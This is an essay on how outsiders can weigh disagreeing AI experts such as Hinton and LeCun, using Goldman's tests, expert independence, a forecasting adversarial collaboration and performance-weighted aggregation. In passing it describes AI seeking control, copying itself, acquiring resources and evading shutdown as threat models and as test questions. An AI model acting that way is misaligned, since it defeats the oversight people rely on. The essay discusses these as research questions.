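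Astral Codex Ten suggests that questions about AI's long-term effects, such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, may depend less on chance than a football match does. A forecaster who understood both AI and economics well might therefore be able to answer them with some confidence. An AI system could perhaps become such a forecaster, but it would be hard to recognise because its record would consist of questions that resolve within months. Among the people in the 2022 tournament, success on nearer questions had no clear connection with any view of the distant future.

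## How can an outsider choose between recognised experts who disagree?

Forecasting scores can't yet show whom to believe about the distant future, so an outsider has to compare rival experts in other ways. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence open to a layperson: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, assessments by qualified judges (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. He thinks this evidence sometimes justifies trusting one expert over another but often leaves a layperson in doubt.

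Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a hard case because they are experts in the same field who disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Two months earlier, LeCun had told *The Wall Street Journal* that such fears were "complete B.S."

Hinton's and LeCun's later statements are closer to each other than their earlier ones. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like "maternal instincts", so that they would care about people even after becoming more intelligent than humans. LeCun replied that he had recommended something similar for years. He wants engineers to build AI that can pursue only the goals people give it, within guardrails such as "submission to humans" and empathy. Both think safety depends on how people design the systems, but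 Hinton is much less confident that people will design them safely.

### Five tests for two experts

Hinton argues that a highly intelligent system would probably seek control, because control helps with almost any goal. He also argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. LeCun answers that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. A layperson can follow both arguments but can't check whether a future system would seek control. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true.

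He suggests watching how the debate goes instead. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no answer, that expert probably knows more. Hinton and LeCun each have a reply to the other, so this test doesn't help much in choosing between them. Levy (2024) adds in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that quick, convincing replies show familiarity with a subject and skill in argument, which a well-prepared lobbyist may also have.

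Credentials do little to help an outsider choose between Hinton and LeCun. They shared a Turing Award, and LeCun was once a researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto. Hinton also has a Nobel prize, but not for his views on controlling AI. Levy observes that when a dispute persists, each side usually has supporters with excellent credentials.

An outsider can learn a little more from the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Hinton left Google in 2023. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models. LeCun therefore has the more obvious financial interest, but it doesn't bear equally on all his claims. While he was at Meta, his dismissal of the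 danger suited his employer, but his doubts about language models did not, since Meta was spending heavily on them. Scientists also care about prestige, as Levy points out, and Hinton's warnings have brought him a much larger audience than his research did. On balance, this test slightly favours Hinton, but it doesn't show how far, if at all, LeCun's interests have affected his judgement.

Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence. In 2000 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but when that day comes, anyone there will be able to check. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have special knowledge, even if outsiders don't understand it.

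Hinton and LeCun both worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers expected little from them, and both turned out to be right. That shared success can't help an outsider choose between them. Their best-known mistakes were in opposite directions. Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists too soon, while LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that even a vastly larger model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer questions about such situations. Neither mistake has much bearing on whether people can control a system more intelligent than themselves.

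Even the outcome may not settle their dispute. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. If AI never causes a catastrophe, Hinton could credit the precautions he had called for, and LeCun could call them unnecessary. Thirty safe years would be weak evidence anyway. Someone who began by thinking a 15% risk over that period and no risk equally plausible would raise the probability of "no risk" from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.85), or about 54%.

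Levy concludes that laypeople can't settle such disputes with these tests, because applying them properly takes expertise. He thinks people mostly use them to extend their existing trust to new sources. His main examples, such as climate-change denial, involve people who deliberately imitate expertise, which Hinton and LeCun don't do. But easy disputes end quickly, so the ones that remain tend to be those the tests can't resolve. The tests can still rule people out. Someone who can't answer basic objections, has done no relevant work and is selling a product fails several of them, so an outsider needn't compare that person with Hinton.

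### Why counting heads can mislead

Hinton and LeCun both have well-known supporters. Bengio shares Hinton's fears, while the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng has long been as dismissive of them as LeCun. Goldman shows that counting the experts on each side can mislead. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

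He explains this with probabilities. Let *H* be a disputed claim and suppose that expert *X* believes it. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is false).

If a second expert, *Y*, also believes *H*, one multiplies by another ratio:

P(*Y* believes *H*, if *X* does and *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H*, if *X* does and *H* is false).

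A blind follower of *X* agrees with *X* whether or not *H* is true, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence about *H*. The same is true of someone who agrees with *X* only 80% of the time, provided the figure is 80% whether or not *H* is true.

For example, suppose that *X* would believe *H* 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. *X*'s belief is then twice as likely if *H* is true, so someone who gave *H* a 50% chance should raise that to about 67% on learning that *X* believes it. An equally good expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 80%, but ten people who believed *H* only because *X* did would leave it at 67%.

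*Y* only has to be independent enough to have caught some of the mistakes that *X* might have made, perhaps by reading *X*'s reasons and trying to refute them before agreeing. Outsiders can rarely tell who has done this. Many people who worry about AI risk belong to a community that reads the same books and forums, and some sceptics may be repeating LeCun. Dependence is not always a fault. Levy notes that scientists constantly and properly rely on one another's results, and that only someone who knows a field well can judge when they rely on them too much.

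In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that opinions that depend on someone else's can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' opinions could count, for example, if they have chosen well whom to follow. If ten capable engineers had each compared Hinton's past judgements with LeCun's and decided to trust Hinton, their choice would be some evidence that Hinton was reliable, even if none of them had studied the danger itself. But an outsider would need to know that they had chosen on good grounds.

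Repeated citations, like repeated opinions, can mislead readers who count each one as separate evidence. In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace had traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column ten years earlier, so the RAND report repeats the mistake and does not independently support the finding.

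### Cognitive islands and trespassers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that in some subjects, which he calls *cognitive islands*, only people who have the skill can recognise it in others. Anyone can see that an engineer's bridge has collapsed, but it may take good moral judgement to recognise good moral judgement in someone else. People with poor judgement will then choose poor advisers, whose advice will make their judgement worse, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Trying harder may not help, because they have to use the same faulty judgement at every step. Someone who finds the arguments about superintelligence persuasive may likewise regard the people who make them as unusually clear thinkers, while a sceptic may take the same arguments as a sign of poor judgement.

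Outsiders will be able to check much of the singularity claim for themselves. For example, anyone will be able to see whether AI can complete a month-long software project by a certain date. Checking is hardest for questions such as whether a superintelligent system would keep the goals its designers gave it, because nobody can observe the answer in advance. Even there, outsiders can check some related predictions, such as whether existing systems try to avoid being switched off in tests.

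Another problem is that experts may pass judgement on questions outside their field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls *epistemic trespassing*. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. By this standard, Hinton and LeCun are both trespassing when they estimate the chance of human extinction. They know how neural networks learn, but that chance also depends on how governments, companies and armies behave.

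Ballantyne allows that trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that their skills transfer to the new field. According to Levy, Mikkel Gerken and Jamie Carlin Watson count any move into another field as trespassing, and so regard much of it as harmless. Scientists from different fields routinely work together, and they can reasonably question a neighbouring field's conclusions. Levy reserves the term for experts who settle a question in another field by assessing the evidence themselves, which he considers unreliable unless that field is clearly corrupt.

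The charge of trespassing also depends on some other field having experts who would do better. No field has such experts for the singularity as a whole, so anyone who judges all of it has to trespass somewhere. An outsider can reduce the problem by asking each expert only about the part they know. LeCun's views on what language models can learn deserve more weight than his views on regulation, and an economist's views on growth deserve more weight than their views on neural networks. Someone still has to put the parts together, though, and no one specialises in doing that.

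### Bringing the two sides together

Researchers can ask the two sides to work out what evidence would change their minds, instead of choosing one expert. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one of these "adversarial collaborations", which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to read, debate online and hold video calls.

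| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
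| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The figures are medians. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

The gap narrowed only slightly, and persuasion was not the only cause. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

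The organisers looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and said what they would believe after either answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

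0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The most useful question the researchers found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. They calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

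Ezra Karger's interview with Luisa Rodriguez helps to explain why the effect is so small. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it came, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but if it didn't, it would fall only to about 0.09%. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding, but would still be far more worried than the sceptics.

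The two groups generally wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's views were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but answers to those questions would do little to change either group's views.

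Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Much of it was about timing, since the groups were fairly close on the next thousand years. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of others.

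Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being swayed by peers could be sensible, if people trust their peers to notice new evidence, or it could be conformity. Either way, Goldman's warning about counting heads applies, because eleven people who influence one another provide less evidence than eleven who don't.

The study was small, and the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the percentages don't represent experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants. The 5% figure also applies to a single question. Several answers together might change more minds, but the researchers don't know how closely the answers are related. Putting Hinton and LeCun through the same exercise would still be useful. Even if they never agreed, an outsider would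 learn which events by 2030 each of them would accept as evidence against his view.

### Weighting experts by their scores

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" is another way to avoid choosing one person. It combines experts' answers but gives more weight to those who do well on a test. The organisers first ask *seed questions*, to which they know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value.

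On 20 such questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest figure about once and above the highest about once. An expert who finds it above the highest figure eight times has been badly overconfident. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The rule is

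weight ∝ calibration × information,

with a weight of zero for anyone whose calibration is below a chosen minimum. Suppose that Ana scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.2 for information, and Ben scores 0.4 and 0.5. Their products are 0.6 and 0.2, so Ana gets 75% of the weight and Ben 25%. Carl gives very narrow ranges but scores 0.0001 for calibration, so he gets none, however famous he is.

Scientists have used the method to assess the danger from a volcano on Montserrat and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise. Critics asked whether the weights improved accuracy on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies by holding back some of the seed questions, and found that weighting experts by performance was usually more accurate than weighting them equally.

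To apply this to AI, organisers would need a good supply of seed questions. They could use test results from unreleased models, if companies shared them in confidence and nobody who already knew the results was asked about them. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would serve a similar purpose. Prominent experts would also have to agree to take part, and some could damage their reputations by doing so.

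It would be harder to show that the seed questions were relevant. Seed questions about ice sheets are a relevant test for an ice-sheet expert because the same physics affects the forecast. Nobody has shown such a link for the control of superintelligent systems, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to views about risk. Sarma and colleagues regard weighting long-range forecasts by track record as an open problem. For now, the method would be easier to justify for separate parts of the claim, such as the growth of computing power or AI's share of research work.

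### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a probability, as an insurer would, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. They must therefore rely on personal judgement, and no one can show skill at estimating the risk of an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which an expert's hunch does not provide.

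The adversarial collaboration supports their point about reliability, since the two groups' final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. But Karger told Rodriguez that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published estimates at least give them something definite to dispute, and researchers could track how the estimates change, as they have tracked economists' inflation forecasts for decades. Karger also grants that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well, and that policymakers have trouble relying on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online.

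One member of the sceptical group thought the exact probability hardly mattered, because a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. This is a strong argument for precautions that require little sacrifice, but a weaker one for measures that require a large sacrifice, such as halting AI development, especially for someone who accepts the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

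Karnofsky argues that waiting for experts to agree is dangerous. He compares the situation to climate change if emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't yet exist. He thinks it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the science to develop before trying to cut emissions. He also thinks that publicising the claim is the best way to attract people who could refute it. He says that anyone who always insists on a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem, and he accepts some risk of "self-delusion and insularity" to avoid this.

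Karnofsky's first argument is reasonable, but it also applies to false alarms, so it can't show which warnings to act on. The second has a drawback that he says little about. An influential claim attracts critics, but it also attracts funding and people who build careers on it, and they have less reason to look for its flaws. Karnofsky does expect people to investigate seriously before they act, which excludes many false alarms, but an outsider then needs a way to judge the investigation.

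As a partial solution, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to settle on a date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Similarly, a government could plan for AI that takes over most AI research within a few years even if most of its advisers expected this to take decades. The team considers trends in computing power and investment much more robust signals than any predicted year.

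They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release those systems. Help for workers can wait for observed job losses, if governments have built the necessary programmes in advance. Some investments, such as building the capacity to test AI systems independently, are useful on any timeline. A government can follow this advice without deciding between Hinton and LeCun. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they also favour measures that work across a range of futures.

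This approach still depends on someone's judgement of which scenarios are plausible enough to study, because officials can't prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can use the dangers of being unprepared to justify almost any precaution, and that premature rules may protect large companies from competition or prevent useful research. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt officials to reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several supposedly important thresholds without a dramatic change in policy.

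The concern about independence also applies to the evidence behind forecasts. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking but released a substantially different version. Forecasters who rely on such scores may repeat a company's exaggeration even if they have no connection with the company.

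Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips. The industry then used it as a shared plan, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a prediction that AGI is near can attract money and staff that bring it nearer, while a warning can lead governments to slow development. An outsider who later checks these forecasts may therefore overrate the optimist's foresight and underrate that of the person who gave the warning.
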